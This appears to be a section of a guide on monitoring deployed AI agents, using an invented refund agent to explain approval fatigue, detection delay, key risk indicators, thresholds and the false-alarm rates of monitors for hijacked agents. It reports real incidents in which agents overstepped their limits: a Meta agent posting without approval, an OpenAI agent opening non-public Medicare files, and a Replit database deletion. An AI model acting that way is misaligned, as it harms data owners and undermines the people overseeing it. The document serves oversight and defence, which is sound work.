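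Anthropic interprets the gradual shift to automatic approval as a sign of growing trust, but acknowledges that some users may have been changing a default setting that made them approve every action. It is also possible that people who dislike the agent leave before their 750th session, so the experienced group contains more of those who trusted it from the start. The results come largely from programmers who were using the agent themselves, and may not apply to employees who supervise a refund agent.

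#### Trust or inattention?

The study found a rising interruption rate, but a company may see its own rate fall. That could mean that the agent makes fewer mistakes and people rightly trust it, or that people have stopped looking. If people object only to real mistakes, the rate is

r = e × c

where e is the share of actions that are wrong and c is the probability that the person catches a wrong one. The same formula applies to rejections. The company observes r, and a fall in either factor lowers it.

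In an invented example, an employee must approve the 300 refunds a month that exceed €200. In the first month, 30 are wrong and the employee rejects 15 of them, a rejection rate of 5% of all 300. Six months later, the employee rejects six, or 2%. The drop could mean that the agent now makes 12 mistakes and the employee still catches half, so six wrong refunds get through. It could also mean that the agent still makes 30 mistakes and the employee catches only a fifth, so 24 get through.

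To find out which, the retailer can add 20 refunds it knows are wrong, with payments disabled. An employee who catches half of all mistakes would reject about ten of them, and one who catches a fifth would reject about four.

Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind with 1,053 paid testers who were using Claude Code. During each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

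The low overall figure may exaggerate the problem, because the testers had less at stake than people working on their own projects and Anthropic published the results to support a product that replaces manual approval with a classifier. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers also had little at stake at the start.

Usage data also suggest that approval can become a habit. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most of the permission requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. But users evidently do object when they have something substantial to judge. The retailer might learn more from an employee's decisions on ten unusual refunds than on a thousand routine ones.

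A change in settings can also distort the rates. Anthropic announced that from 14 August 2026 new Claude Code sessions on several plans would start in auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions and users see fewer approval requests. Approval counts before and after the change measure different things, so a monitor should store the permission mode with each session.

### Detection delay in real incidents

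Detection delay is the time between a harmful event and the moment someone responsible learns of it. In the Replit case it was probably less than a day, since Athrappully dates the deletion to 18 July, the day Lemkin posted about it. Two cases from 2026 had very different delays.

#### Meta: about two hours

In March 2026 an engineer at Meta asked an internal agent to analyse a technical question from the company's forum. The agent posted a wrong answer there without the engineer's approval. An employee who followed it exposed company and user data to colleagues who were not authorized to see it. The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* reported this from internal messages and an incident report. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said that no user data was mishandled.

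The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* says the exposure lasted nearly two hours, while ITPro says it lasted over two hours. Both cite The Information. If someone at Meta ended the exposure deliberately, the company must have learned of it within about two hours. Neither article identifies which record alerted the company.

Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson's statement to The Verge that the agent did nothing except answer a question. The agent's trace would therefore have contained the unapproved post but not the employee's change that exposed the data, so a monitor that followed only the trace would have missed the exposure. A record of who could open which data would have shown it, whoever made the change.

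#### Medicare: weeks for OpenAI, months for the government

On 18 June 2026, early on 19 June in Australia, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model, and the agent's task was to research medical spending. The agency that runs Medicare is called Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that a minister tabled in parliament:

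| Date in Australia | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | At most 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI learned of the access in August, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), so its own detection delay was between 43 and 54 days. After the revelations about Hugging Face, the company reviewed records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and found the incident. OpenAI evidently had records of the run in June, but nobody recognised what they showed until the review.

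The government's systems didn't detect the access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

Another 29 days passed between OpenAI's internal note and its email. This delay was in reporting, so a better monitor would not have shortened it. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company would notify affected parties immediately in future. OpenAI is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. If it finds another breach from that month, that breach will have gone undetected for close to a year.

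#### Comparing the cases

| Case | Detection delay | Record that revealed it | Record that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Probably less than a day | A failed batch job at the application layer | The agent's messages |
| Meta | About two hours or less | Not identified in the reports | Probably the agent's trace, which would not have contained the employee's change |
| Medicare | 43 to 54 days for OpenAI, 84 for Services Australia | OpenAI's records of its agents' runs | The government's monitoring of its own systems |

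Application records were not always the first to reveal the harm. In the Replit case, missing data broke a job that someone needed, so the loss soon became obvious. The Medicare access apparently disrupted nothing that anyone noticed, and evidence from the company running the agent exposed it. A missing payment from the refund agent resembles the Replit case because the customer will ask about it. A copied customer list is more like the Medicare case, so the retailer can't count on a complaint to reveal it.

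Three cases are too few to estimate a typical delay, and they are not a random sample, because the table can include only incidents that someone detected.

The delay also affects how much of the damage a company can undo. Replit's *Data recovery* says customers can now restore a production database to an earlier point, and the Core plan keeps seven days of history. Lemkin would have been within that limit. If a Core customer took as long to notice a deletion as OpenAI took to notice the Medicare access, they would need a separate backup.

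## How to turn signals into key risk indicators

The refund agent produces far more signals than the retailer's staff can watch. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measure built from one or more signals and tracked against a threshold to warn of rising risk. For example, a refund call without an earlier order look-up is a signal. The number of such calls per 1,000 refund calls becomes a KRI once the retailer has set a threshold and decided who must act when it is reached and what they will do.

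### Origins in banking

Key risk indicators (KRIs) come from operational risk management, the part of banking that deals with losses from failed processes, people and systems rather than from bad loans or falling prices. International principles for the field date from the Basel Committee's *Sound Practices for the Management and Supervision of Operational Risk* (2003). The committee, a group of bank supervisors, revised the principles in 2011, after the financial crisis. In 2014 it reviewed how banks were applying them and listed KRIs among the tools that needed further guidance. The current version is *Revisions to the principles for the sound management of operational risk* (2021).

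Capital rules gave banks another reason to collect indicators. Under Basel II, banks that used their own models to calculate capital for operational losses had to include "business environment and internal control factors". Indicators could supply these, but O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Key Risk Indicators* notes that the factors "proved elusive". The Institute of Operational Risk's guide *Key Risk Indicators* (2010) likewise found too little consensus to recommend a way of using indicators in capital calculations. Banks therefore had plenty of practice choosing and reporting indicators before they agreed on how to estimate losses from them.

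### Risk, control and performance indicators

The Institute of Operational Risk distinguishes three kinds of indicator. The table adds the raw signal and gives an example of each for the refund agent.

| Kind | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw signal | One observation | One refund call without an order look-up |
| Risk indicator (KRI) | Exposure to a particular risk | Refund calls without a look-up, per 1,000 refund calls |
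| Control indicator (KCI) | How well a safeguard works | Share of refunds above €200 that the software held for approval |
| Performance indicator (KPI) | Progress toward a target | Share of emails answered within an hour |

One number can belong to several of these categories, depending on who uses it. In the Institute's example, a bank counts trades the other party has not yet confirmed. For the staff who obtain confirmations, the count shows how well their control works. For the dealers, it measures performance, because their errors cause some of the delays. The staff who settle the trades treat it as a risk indicator, because unconfirmed trades are more likely to fail.

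A number becomes a risk indicator when it is explicitly linked to a particular risk. The number of emails the agent answers has no such link by itself, although the retailer needs it to calculate rates. The Institute calls an indicator "key" if it tracks an especially important risk or tracks a risk especially well.

#### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator changes before the harm occurs, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. Managers usually want leading indicators, but the Institute considers truly leading ones rare. Those that exist mostly measure causes, such as the state of the people, processes and technology behind an activity. For the refund agent, these might include the number of edits to the system prompt in a week or of tools added. Such counts rise early but don't show what will go wrong, and most edits are harmless.

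Refund calls without a look-up are a later and more specific warning. The agent has already skipped a step, though the customer may still have received the right amount. Reversed refunds are a lagging indicator.

Extending a lagging indicator's trend line into next month only shows where the value would go if nothing else changed, so it does not make the indicator a leading one. Some indicators are harder to classify. A count of unresolved complaints measures past failures, but the Institute points out that ignoring the complaints could lead to a lawsuit, so the count is also a sign of possible future loss.

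### Capability thresholds and behaviour in use

Companies that build AI models (developers) and companies that deploy agents need different indicators. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) is written for developers. Under this framework, a developer first sets a risk tolerance, a level of risk it commits not to exceed, such as a 10% chance per year that someone uses the model to damage critical infrastructure. The developer then translates the tolerance into pairs of thresholds. If a risk indicator reaches its threshold, the paired control indicator must reach its own threshold too.

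Campos and colleagues consider a model's capability the most important risk indicator for developers. Their fictional example uses Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. If a model solves 60% of them, the developer must protect it at a specified security level to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. If the developer can't, it must stop development until it can. To connect test scores with damage, Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which tasks a model would have to complete before it could raise a criminal group's chance of success by, say, ten percentage points. They concede that such links are still hard to establish.

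Few developers have published numerical thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers in December 2025. Eight scored 10% or less for quantitative key risk indicator (KRI) thresholds, which means their frameworks barely mentioned them, if at all. Many used phrases like "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". OpenAI was an exception, with a threshold for AI self-improvement that is met when a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. No developer scored above 10% on quantitative indicators for its safeguards in deployment, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.

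Developers can also remove thresholds from their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. In July 2025, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests.

These scores measure published commitments, so a developer with good internal thresholds could score badly. The criteria come from the framework by Campos and colleagues, and SaferAI produced both the framework and the assessment. Some of the assessed documents have since changed. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced the policy that the assessment covers.

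A capability threshold is of little use to the retailer because the model's capability changes only when the provider changes the model. The capability would also be the same for two retailers using the same model, even if only one lets its agent change customers' payout accounts. The retailer needs indicators of what its agent does in use. Campos and colleagues allow for such indicators after release, suggesting that developers could track real incidents through usage logs.

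### From a harm to an indicator

The following procedure combines ideas from bank practice with the three layers:

1. Name the harm.
2. Trace the path to it through the layers.
3. Choose the earliest layer where a sign of it is both visible and specific.
4. Add an indicator from a later layer to confirm it.
5. Divide by exposure.
6. Set thresholds, an owner and an action.

The procedure starts with the harm because companies otherwise tend to measure whatever their software already counts. Misleading replies are harder to count than tool calls, errors and response times. The Institute of Operational Risk recommends indicators that are simple and cheap to collect, which could reinforce this habit. Those criteria are sensible for choosing between two indicators of the same harm but poor for choosing which harms to monitor.

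Some harms will have no automatic indicator. To find misleading replies, for example, the retailer might have an employee read 100 randomly chosen replies a week. Even if none were misleading, the true rate could be as high as about 3% (at the usual 95% confidence level), or 600 replies a day. The retailer should record this as a gap in its monitoring instead of reporting that it found no problem.

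#### Choosing the layer

Suppose the harm is a refund that the retailer doesn't owe. This can start when the model requests a payment without looking up the order. The trace then contains a refund call with no successful look-up before it. The ledger records the payment, and an employee may reverse it weeks later.

A sign is visible if it appears in most cases of the fault, and specific if it seldom appears without the fault. In this invented example, the earliest sign would be a low model-layer probability for the refund amount. It flags 30 of every 1,000 refund calls but only one of the two that lack a look-up, so it is neither visible nor specific. The missing look-up in the trace is both visible and specific, because the software can check every run for it. A reversed refund is also fairly specific, but it arrives later. The retailer therefore takes its main indicator from the orchestration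 layer and uses reversals to confirm it.

Other harms require indicators at other layers. If the provider changes the model and its decisions get worse, repeated test prompts can show this at the model layer before many customers are affected. If a thief uses the agent's password, the earliest sign is a payment in the ledger. If no single record is specific to the harm, as with the changed payout accounts in the example of 10,000 refunds, the indicator has to combine two records.

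Confirmed outcomes help to interpret a change in a signal. If refund calls without an order look-up double, and reversals counted the same length of time after the refund also double, the missing look-ups are probably costing money. If reversals stay the same, the agent may be getting the order details from somewhere else, or employees may not have noticed the wrong payments yet.

#### Dividing by exposure

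Exposure is the number of opportunities for the harm to occur. Aviation regulators limit catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, a standard that Campos and colleagues cite as an example to follow. If the limit were set per year instead, it would become stricter whenever people flew more.

The choice of exposure can change what an indicator appears to show. Suppose an agent completes 20,000 runs in a day and makes 15,000 refund calls, 30 of them without a look-up. That is 1.5 per 1,000 runs or 2 per 1,000 refund calls. If half the customers who want refunds start asking about deliveries instead, the agent makes 7,500 refund calls and skips 15 look-ups. The rate per run halves, but the agent is still just as likely to skip a look-up when it pays a refund. Refund calls are the better measure of exposure here because only they can lead to this harm.

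### Six indicators for the refund agent

The table applies the procedure to six harms or stages of harm, with two indicators for each layer.

| Layer | Indicator | Warns of | Timing | Owner and first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Wrong decisions per 500 fixed test cases | A change in the model that makes decisions worse | Leading | Head of engineering: send refunds to staff or return to the old version |
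| Model | Emails that a classifier flags for planted instructions, per 1,000 emails | Manipulation of the agent | Leading | Head of security: hold the flagged runs and read them |
| Orchestration | Refund calls without a successful order look-up, per 1,000 refund calls | Refunds that the retailer doesn't owe | Leading | Head of payments: read the runs, then require approval |
| Orchestration | Refund calls that the software repeated after a time-out, per 1,000 refund calls | Double payments | Leading | Head of engineering: turn off automatic retries |
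| Application | Refunds reversed within seven days, per 1,000 refunds that are at least seven days old | Wrong payments of any kind | Lagging | Head of payments: compare with the traces |
| Application | Payments from the agent's account that the agent did not report, per 10,000 payments | Use of the agent's password by someone else | Lagging | Head of security: replace the password |

Naming an owner for each threshold in advance saves time when an indicator crosses it. The Institute of Operational Risk gives the example of a company that refers staff turnover to a risk committee at 20% and to the board at 25%. The retailer could have an engineer on duty investigate at the first threshold and give the head of payments authority to stop automatic refunds at the second, so that the indicator leads to action as well as a report.

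The Institute doesn't recommend six or any other fixed number of indicators. It advises companies to start with a small set and collect the data by hand. It says many organisations made a fundamental error by building costly automatic connections on the assumption that their indicators would never change.

#### Goodhart's law

Once an indicator has an owner, people may start to manage the number instead of the risk. The Institute cites Goodhart's law in warning of this. The law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down when someone uses it for control.

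Suppose the retailer tells its engineers to reduce the number of refund calls without a look-up. They could add an automatic look-up before every payment, after the model has chosen the amount. The indicator would fall to zero, but the agent would pay the same wrong amounts. They could also add an instruction to the system prompt to always look up the order first. The model might then look up the order but not use the result.

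The confirming indicator gives some protection. If missing look-ups fall to zero but reversals stay the same, the first indicator has probably stopped tracking the harm. The protection is weaker if the same engineers can influence both numbers, for example by making reversals harder to record. Campos and colleagues recommend separating the managers who make decisions about a risk from the experts who advise and challenge them. The retailer could apply this by having someone outside the engineering team calculate the indicators and read a few randomly chosen runs each month.

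Goodhart's law is a reason to check indicators, but it does not show that they are useless. The missing look-ups indicator became misleading only after the engineers had a reason to change it without changing the agent's decisions. Until then, it could reveal unintended faults.

### Setting a threshold

The retailer tracks refund calls without a look-up separately for each product group. In this example, which uses invented figures, kitchen appliances account for 7,000 of the retailer's 105,000 refund calls a week. Normally 2 in 1,000 lack a look-up, so the retailer expects 14 such calls a week. The software records them but doesn't block them.

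If the calls occur independently and at a constant rate, their weekly number follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. Its standard deviation, a measure of the usual spread around the average, is the square root of the expected number:

√14 ≈ 3.7

The retailer sets an amber threshold at two standard deviations above the average and a red one at three, rounded up to whole calls:

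amber = 14 + 2 × 3.74 = 21.5, so 22

red = 14 + 3 × 3.74 = 25.2, so 26

If nothing has changed, about one week in 35 (2.9%) will reach amber by chance. About 0.26% of weeks will reach red, which is less than once every seven years. Two amber weeks in a row would happen by chance about once in 1,200 weeks, so the retailer could reasonably treat the second as red.

Chance also affects how quickly the thresholds reveal a real change. If the rate doubled to 4 in 1,000, the first week would have an 89% chance of reaching amber and a 67% chance of reaching red. If it rose to only 3 in 1,000, more than half of weeks would stay below amber. Lower thresholds would reveal small changes sooner but cause more false alarms.

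#### Why the product groups matter

The expected number for all product groups together is 210 a week, with a standard deviation of 14.5. If the rate doubled for kitchen appliances alone, the total would rise to 224, an increase of less than one standard deviation that would look normal. The same 14 extra calls would raise the expected count for kitchen appliances to 28, above the red threshold. But a fault that affected all groups slightly would show up sooner in the combined count, so the retailer should track both the combined count and the count for each group.

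#### When the volume or the period changes

The thresholds depend on the number of refund calls. In a week with 14,000 calls after Christmas, the retailer would expect 28 without a look-up even if the agent behaved normally, and a fixed red threshold of 26 would probably raise a false alarm. For n refund calls and a normal rate r, the threshold at z standard deviations is

threshold = nr + z√(nr)

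For 14,000 calls, this gives 39 for amber and 44 for red.

A fixed rate would not solve the problem, because small samples vary more and need a wider margin. The red threshold of 26 in 7,000 is 3.7 per 1,000. On a day with 1,000 calls, four calls without a look-up would be enough to exceed that rate, and this would happen by chance on about 14% of normal days, or about once a week.

Narayanan and Nagaraj had a similar problem in their simulation of a bank's agents. Their monitor compares an agent's recent reasoning with a reference set of approved runs. When they set the limit by comparing two halves of the reference set, the monitor gave a first-stage warning for about 90% of the normal agents in the highest risk tier, because the halves differed in size from the samples it compares in use. The false warnings went away when they set the limit with samples of matching sizes.

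#### When the Poisson assumption fails

Missing look-ups may not be independent. If the order database is down for ten minutes, the agent might skip several look-ups in a row, so some weeks will have far more than others. The retailer can check for this by comparing the average and variance of past weekly counts, which should be about equal if the counts follow a Poisson distribution. If the average is 14 and the variance is 42, the standard deviation is 6.5 (the square root of 42), and the amber and red thresholds, set two and three standard deviations above the average, become 27 and 34. The old red threshold of 26 would then be below the new amber one.

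### Normal variation and tolerable loss

The retailer can use the thresholds of 22 and 26 to tell whether the agent has changed, but it needs an estimate of the loss to work out how much damage it can accept.

Suppose one in ten refunds without a look-up turns out to be wrong and each wrong refund costs the retailer €50. Each missing look-up then costs €5 on average, so the normal 14 a week cost €70 and 26 would cost €130. If the retailer is willing to lose €1,000 a week, the loss-based limit is 200 missing look-ups a week. With a red threshold of 26, the retailer would therefore learn of a change long before the losses became unacceptable.

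A stable level can also be unacceptable. Suppose the agent normally changes three payout accounts a week without a request, and each change costs €400 on average. Three changes in a week would raise no alarm because that is the normal level, but the €1,200 loss exceeds the retailer's limit of €1,000. The remedy is to remove the agent's permission to change accounts, since no threshold can make the normal level acceptable.

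The two limits also respond differently to slow changes. If the retailer recalculates "normal" every week from the previous four weeks, the threshold will rise along with the problem. An increase of 5% a week doubles the rate in about 14 weeks, but each week's rate is only about 13% above the average of the previous four. A limit based on loss or on a fixed reference period stays where it is. The retailer should therefore change the reference period only after someone has checked that the agent was working properly during the new one.

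Campos and colleagues distinguish a developer's risk tolerance from the threshold of an indicator. They prefer that regulators set the tolerance, because much of the harm from a powerful model would fall on the public. Similarly, the retailer can decide how much of its own money to risk, but it has less claim to decide how many customers may go without a refund they are owed.

### Published indicator sets

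A company that has just deployed its first agent has no history from which to calculate normal variation, so it might want to borrow thresholds from others. The Institute of Operational Risk advises caution when comparing indicators between companies, because few have the same mix of risks. The published thresholds for AI agents are also based on little data.

*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) proposes seven indicators for hospitals that use many agents. It defines four levels of maturity, from improvised to optimised, and a hospital must meet all seven of a level's thresholds to reach it. The paper gives a basis for each set of thresholds, which makes it easier to judge how much to rely on them.

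| Indicator | Level 2 | Level 4 | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a named owner | At least 80% | At least 99% | Expert-derived |
| Median time to revoke an agent's credentials | At most 14 days | At most 48 hours | Expert-derived |
| Tool calls logged | At least 60% | At least 95% | Regulatory expectation |
| Agents without an active owner or approval | At most 10% | At most 2% | Simulation parameter |
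| Workflows limited to the patient data they need | At least 60% | At least 95% | Regulatory expectation |
| Agents outside their approved configuration | At most 15% | At most 3% | Assumption |
| Incidents per agent per month | At most 0.10 | At most 0.02 | Expert-derived |

None of the thresholds comes from observed losses. Even those labelled "regulatory expectation" involve judgement, because HIPAA, the US law on health data, has no rules specifically for agents, as Prakash and colleagues acknowledge.

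Most of the seven are control indicators in the Institute's sense, although Prakash and colleagues call them all KPIs. They show whether a hospital knows who is responsible for its agents and can switch them off. That is useful, but an agent with a named owner and complete logs can still give a patient the wrong appointment. Of the seven, the incident rate measures harm most directly, but it includes only incidents that someone recognises and reports.

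The incident rate is also awkward because it is measured per agent per month, regardless of how often the agent runs. At level 4, each agent may cause at most 0.02 incidents a month, or one in 50 months. That is one incident in 30 million runs for an agent with 20,000 runs a day, and one in 30,000 for an agent with 20 runs a day. The busier agent therefore has to be a thousand times as reliable per run to meet the same standard.

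Narayanan and Nagaraj propose scoring each agent in a bank's inventory. The manager of the business line rates the harm an agent could do on a scale of 1 to 10, and the chief risk officer or a delegate must countersign the rating. A second score measures how independently the agent acts, from 1 (a human approves every action) to 5 (no human review). The refund agent would score about 4, because staff see only the exceptions. A third score is a weighted count of the tools an agent has, whether or not it uses them. These scores can help a bank decide which agents to watch most closely, but they would not show that an agent had begun to behave differently.

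Some indicators with "agentic AI" in their description measure the effects of company decisions rather than the behavior of individual agents. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) assess how a company's decisions about deploying agents affect society's ability to cope with failures. They applied their indicators to Microsoft's public documents, which don't record what individual agents did.

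### Does an indicator predict losses?

Prakash and colleagues tested whether their indicators give early warning by simulating three hospitals that did not govern their agents. They compared the share of agents without an owner, and the share outside their approved configuration, with the incident rate one month later. The correlations were about 0.6 for the medium-sized hospital and about 0.4 for the small one. For the large hospital they were about −0.5, meaning that higher shares were followed by fewer incidents. Prakash and colleagues suggest that incidents there had levelled off while the other problems continued to grow.

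This test provides little evidence about real hospitals, because Prakash and colleagues chose the probabilities of all the simulated events themselves. The positive correlations may also partly reflect a shared trend. In the simulation, ownership gets worse over time when nobody governs the agents, and any two measures that both rise from month to month will correlate. The negative result is still a useful warning that an indicator can work for one size of organisation and mislead another.

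The retailer can run a better test because it can connect individual runs with individual losses. It should wait at least six weeks after the last payment before counting reversals, since they can take that long. Suppose that over ten weeks the agent made 140 refund calls for kitchen appliances without a look-up, and employees later reversed 14 of those refunds, or 10%. At the average rate of 0.5%, the retailer would expect about one reversal, so the indicator clearly identifies riskier refunds.

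The result would not prove that the missing look-ups caused the wrong payments. Confusing emails might lead the agent both to skip the look-up and to misjudge the refund. In that case, the indicator would still be a good warning, but forcing the agent to look up every order might not reduce the losses.

This kind of test is impossible for a harm that has never occurred. If nobody has used the agent to copy the customer list, the retailer has no losses to compare with its indicator. It can instead export a list of invented customers and check whether the indicator responds and the owner acts. That would test detection and response, but not how likely a real theft is. The threshold therefore remains a judgement, and the retailer should label it as one and set a date to review it.

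## False alarms and the combination of signals

A weekly count of missing look-ups summarises thousands of refund calls, so the retailer can choose a threshold that rarely raises a false alarm. But a monitor that checks each run separately checks 20,000 runs a day, nearly all of them harmless, so even a low error rate produces more false alerts than correct ones.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 10 of the refund agent's 20,000 daily runs do harm. (All figures about the retailer are again invented.) A monitor catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Each day it raises 9 correct alerts and about 200 false ones, so only about 4% of its alerts are correct. At ten minutes per alert, reading them all takes about 35 staff hours a day.

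The general formula is

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of runs that do harm, r is the share of harmful runs that the monitor catches, and f is the share of harmless runs that it flags. When π is small, f matters far more than r. If the monitor caught all 10 harmful runs, precision would rise only from 4.3% to 4.8%. If it flagged 0.1% of harmless runs instead of 1%, precision would rise to 31%. To make half of its alerts correct, it could flag only one harmless run in about 2,200.

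Ignoring π when judging an alert is called the base-rate fallacy. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) credit Axelsson with formalising the problem for computer security and consider it a primary cause of alert fatigue two decades later.

The retailer has to decide what counts as a false alert before it can measure precision. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists three possibilities in its title. For the refund agent, a planted instruction that the model ignored would be an attempt, and a €480 refund for ten kettles would be a benign trigger. Neither does harm, but the retailer would want to know about the attempt.

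### Detectors at realistic attack rates

Published test results often hide the problem because their test sets contain a high proportion of attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, checked eleven evaluations of detectors that look for compromised or abnormal runs. In the test sets that mixed good and bad runs, 16% to 86% of the runs were bad.

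They then tested several detectors of their own on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic traces, and calculated what each detector's precision would be if 2% of runs were hijacked. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a released prompt that asks a language model whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. The last column of the table applies the formula to the refund agent's rate of 0.05%.

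| What the detector reads | AUROC | Attacks caught | Harmless runs flagged | Precision at 2% | Precision at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, such as the length of the run | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 0.1% |
| Behaviour and counts of each tool | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 0.2% |
| Behaviour and the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 0.8% |
| Requests and actions (AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 0.2% |

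AUROC stays the same when attacks become rarer, but precision falls. The detector with an AUROC of 0.879 would raise 12 false alerts for every correct one at a 2% attack rate, and about 500 at the refund agent's rate.

Precision also depends on the mix of harmless runs. The same detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless examples chosen to be difficult. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives.

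Another detector, which read the full text of each run, flagged none of the 825 harmless test runs. With so few runs, its true false-positive rate could still be about 0.4%, which would give it a precision of only about 8% for the refund agent. It had also mostly learned the templates that produced the synthetic data. On AgentDojo, a different benchmark with recorded agent runs, it did no better than chance and flagged nothing. AlignmentCheck transferred to AgentDojo, with an AUROC of 0.930, but with the Llama model its precision would be only 9.6% at a 2% attack rate.

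New tools can increase false alarms. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names from the detector that reads tool sequences, the share of harmless runs it flagged rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Hiding some names at random during training largely prevented the increase. The retailer should therefore remeasure its monitor's false-positive rate whenever it gives the agent a new tool.

Precision also falls when ordinary failures are rare. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a detector with a precision of 97% to 99% on test data in which 87% of runs had failed. At a setting that catches 63% of failures and flags 10% of good runs, the paper calculates that precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% failed. It recommends choosing the threshold based on how many alerts the staff can handle.

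### Adding a second check

The retailer can have a second, more careful monitor read only the 209 runs that the first one flagged. Suppose the second monitor keeps 95% of the correct alerts and 5% of the false ones.

| Stage | Harmful runs | Harmless runs | Share harmful | Time to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 10 | 19,990 | 0.05% | 3,333 hours |
| Flagged by the first monitor | 9 | 200 | 4% | 35 hours |
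| Kept by the second check | 8.55 | 10 | 46% | 3 hours |

Total detection falls from 90% to 85.5%, because the second check discards some correct alerts and can't recover the harmful run that the first monitor missed. The retailer saves about 32 hours of review a day and misses an extra 0.45 harmful runs. If an hour of review costs €30, the saving comes to roughly €2,100 for each additional missed run. The second check is therefore worthwhile for wrong refunds of €48, but perhaps not for a stolen customer list. (This leaves out the computing cost of the check.)

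The 5% rate has to be measured on harmless runs that the first monitor flagged. A check that wrongly keeps 5% of randomly chosen harmless runs may keep a much larger share of the flagged ones, because they look suspicious. If it kept 40% of them, 80 false alerts would remain, precision would be about 10%, and the review would take 15 hours.

### What long queues do to reviewers

These calculations assume that a reviewer recognises every harmful run in the queue. Experience in security operations centres, where analysts read alerts about possible attacks on a company's computers, suggests that reviewers will miss some. These analysts face thousands of alerts a day, and Srikumar and Nguyen cite a figure of 71% experiencing burnout. That figure does not show how much of the burnout comes from false alerts.

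Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue as a state in which at least one of three measures exceeds what the organisation can tolerate: the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious, the share of alerts that nobody decides on, and the fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift. They report that analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alerts, skimming by severity and relying too much on the severity scores their tools assign. At one centre, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

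Suppose the retailer has two reviewers with 16 working hours a day between them. They can read 96 of the 209 alerts. If they read alerts in random order, they will reach about four of the nine harmful runs that the monitor flagged, and the other five will remain in the queue.

People also miss a larger share of cases when those cases are rare, even without a backlog. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the images were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common.

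Having several people vote did not help in the 10% condition. If each reviewer independently recognises a harmful case with probability p, a majority of three recognises it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The vote's chance of being right is higher than one person's chance, p, only if p is above one half. With p = 0.489, the vote's chance is 0.483. In the experiment, misses rose as the number of voters grew from one to seven.

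The second check may therefore increase the number of harmful runs that reviewers find. If they recognised half of the harmful runs in the long queue and 80% in the short one, they would find 4.5 a day without the second check and 6.8 with it. Both percentages are guesses, and results from students looking at cells are an imperfect guide to how well employees review refunds.

Training can reduce the effect. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) summarises an experiment by Dutt and colleagues in which people judged simulated security alarms, 32% of which were real. People trained on a set with 52% real alarms found more of the real ones and raised fewer false alarms than people trained on a set with 12% real alarms.

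Epping and colleagues found something similar in a field experiment on a platform for labelling medical images. They kept the share of cancerous cells at 20% in the unlabelled images but varied it in the images that gave workers feedback. Workers missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images were cancerous. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses, and statistically correcting the combined probabilities improved the results further. The retailer already has a reason to mix known wrong refunds into its reviewers' work, to check whether they are paying attention. This experiment suggests that making such cases common and telling reviewers the right answer afterwards could also make them better reviewers.

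### When monitors from different layers help each other

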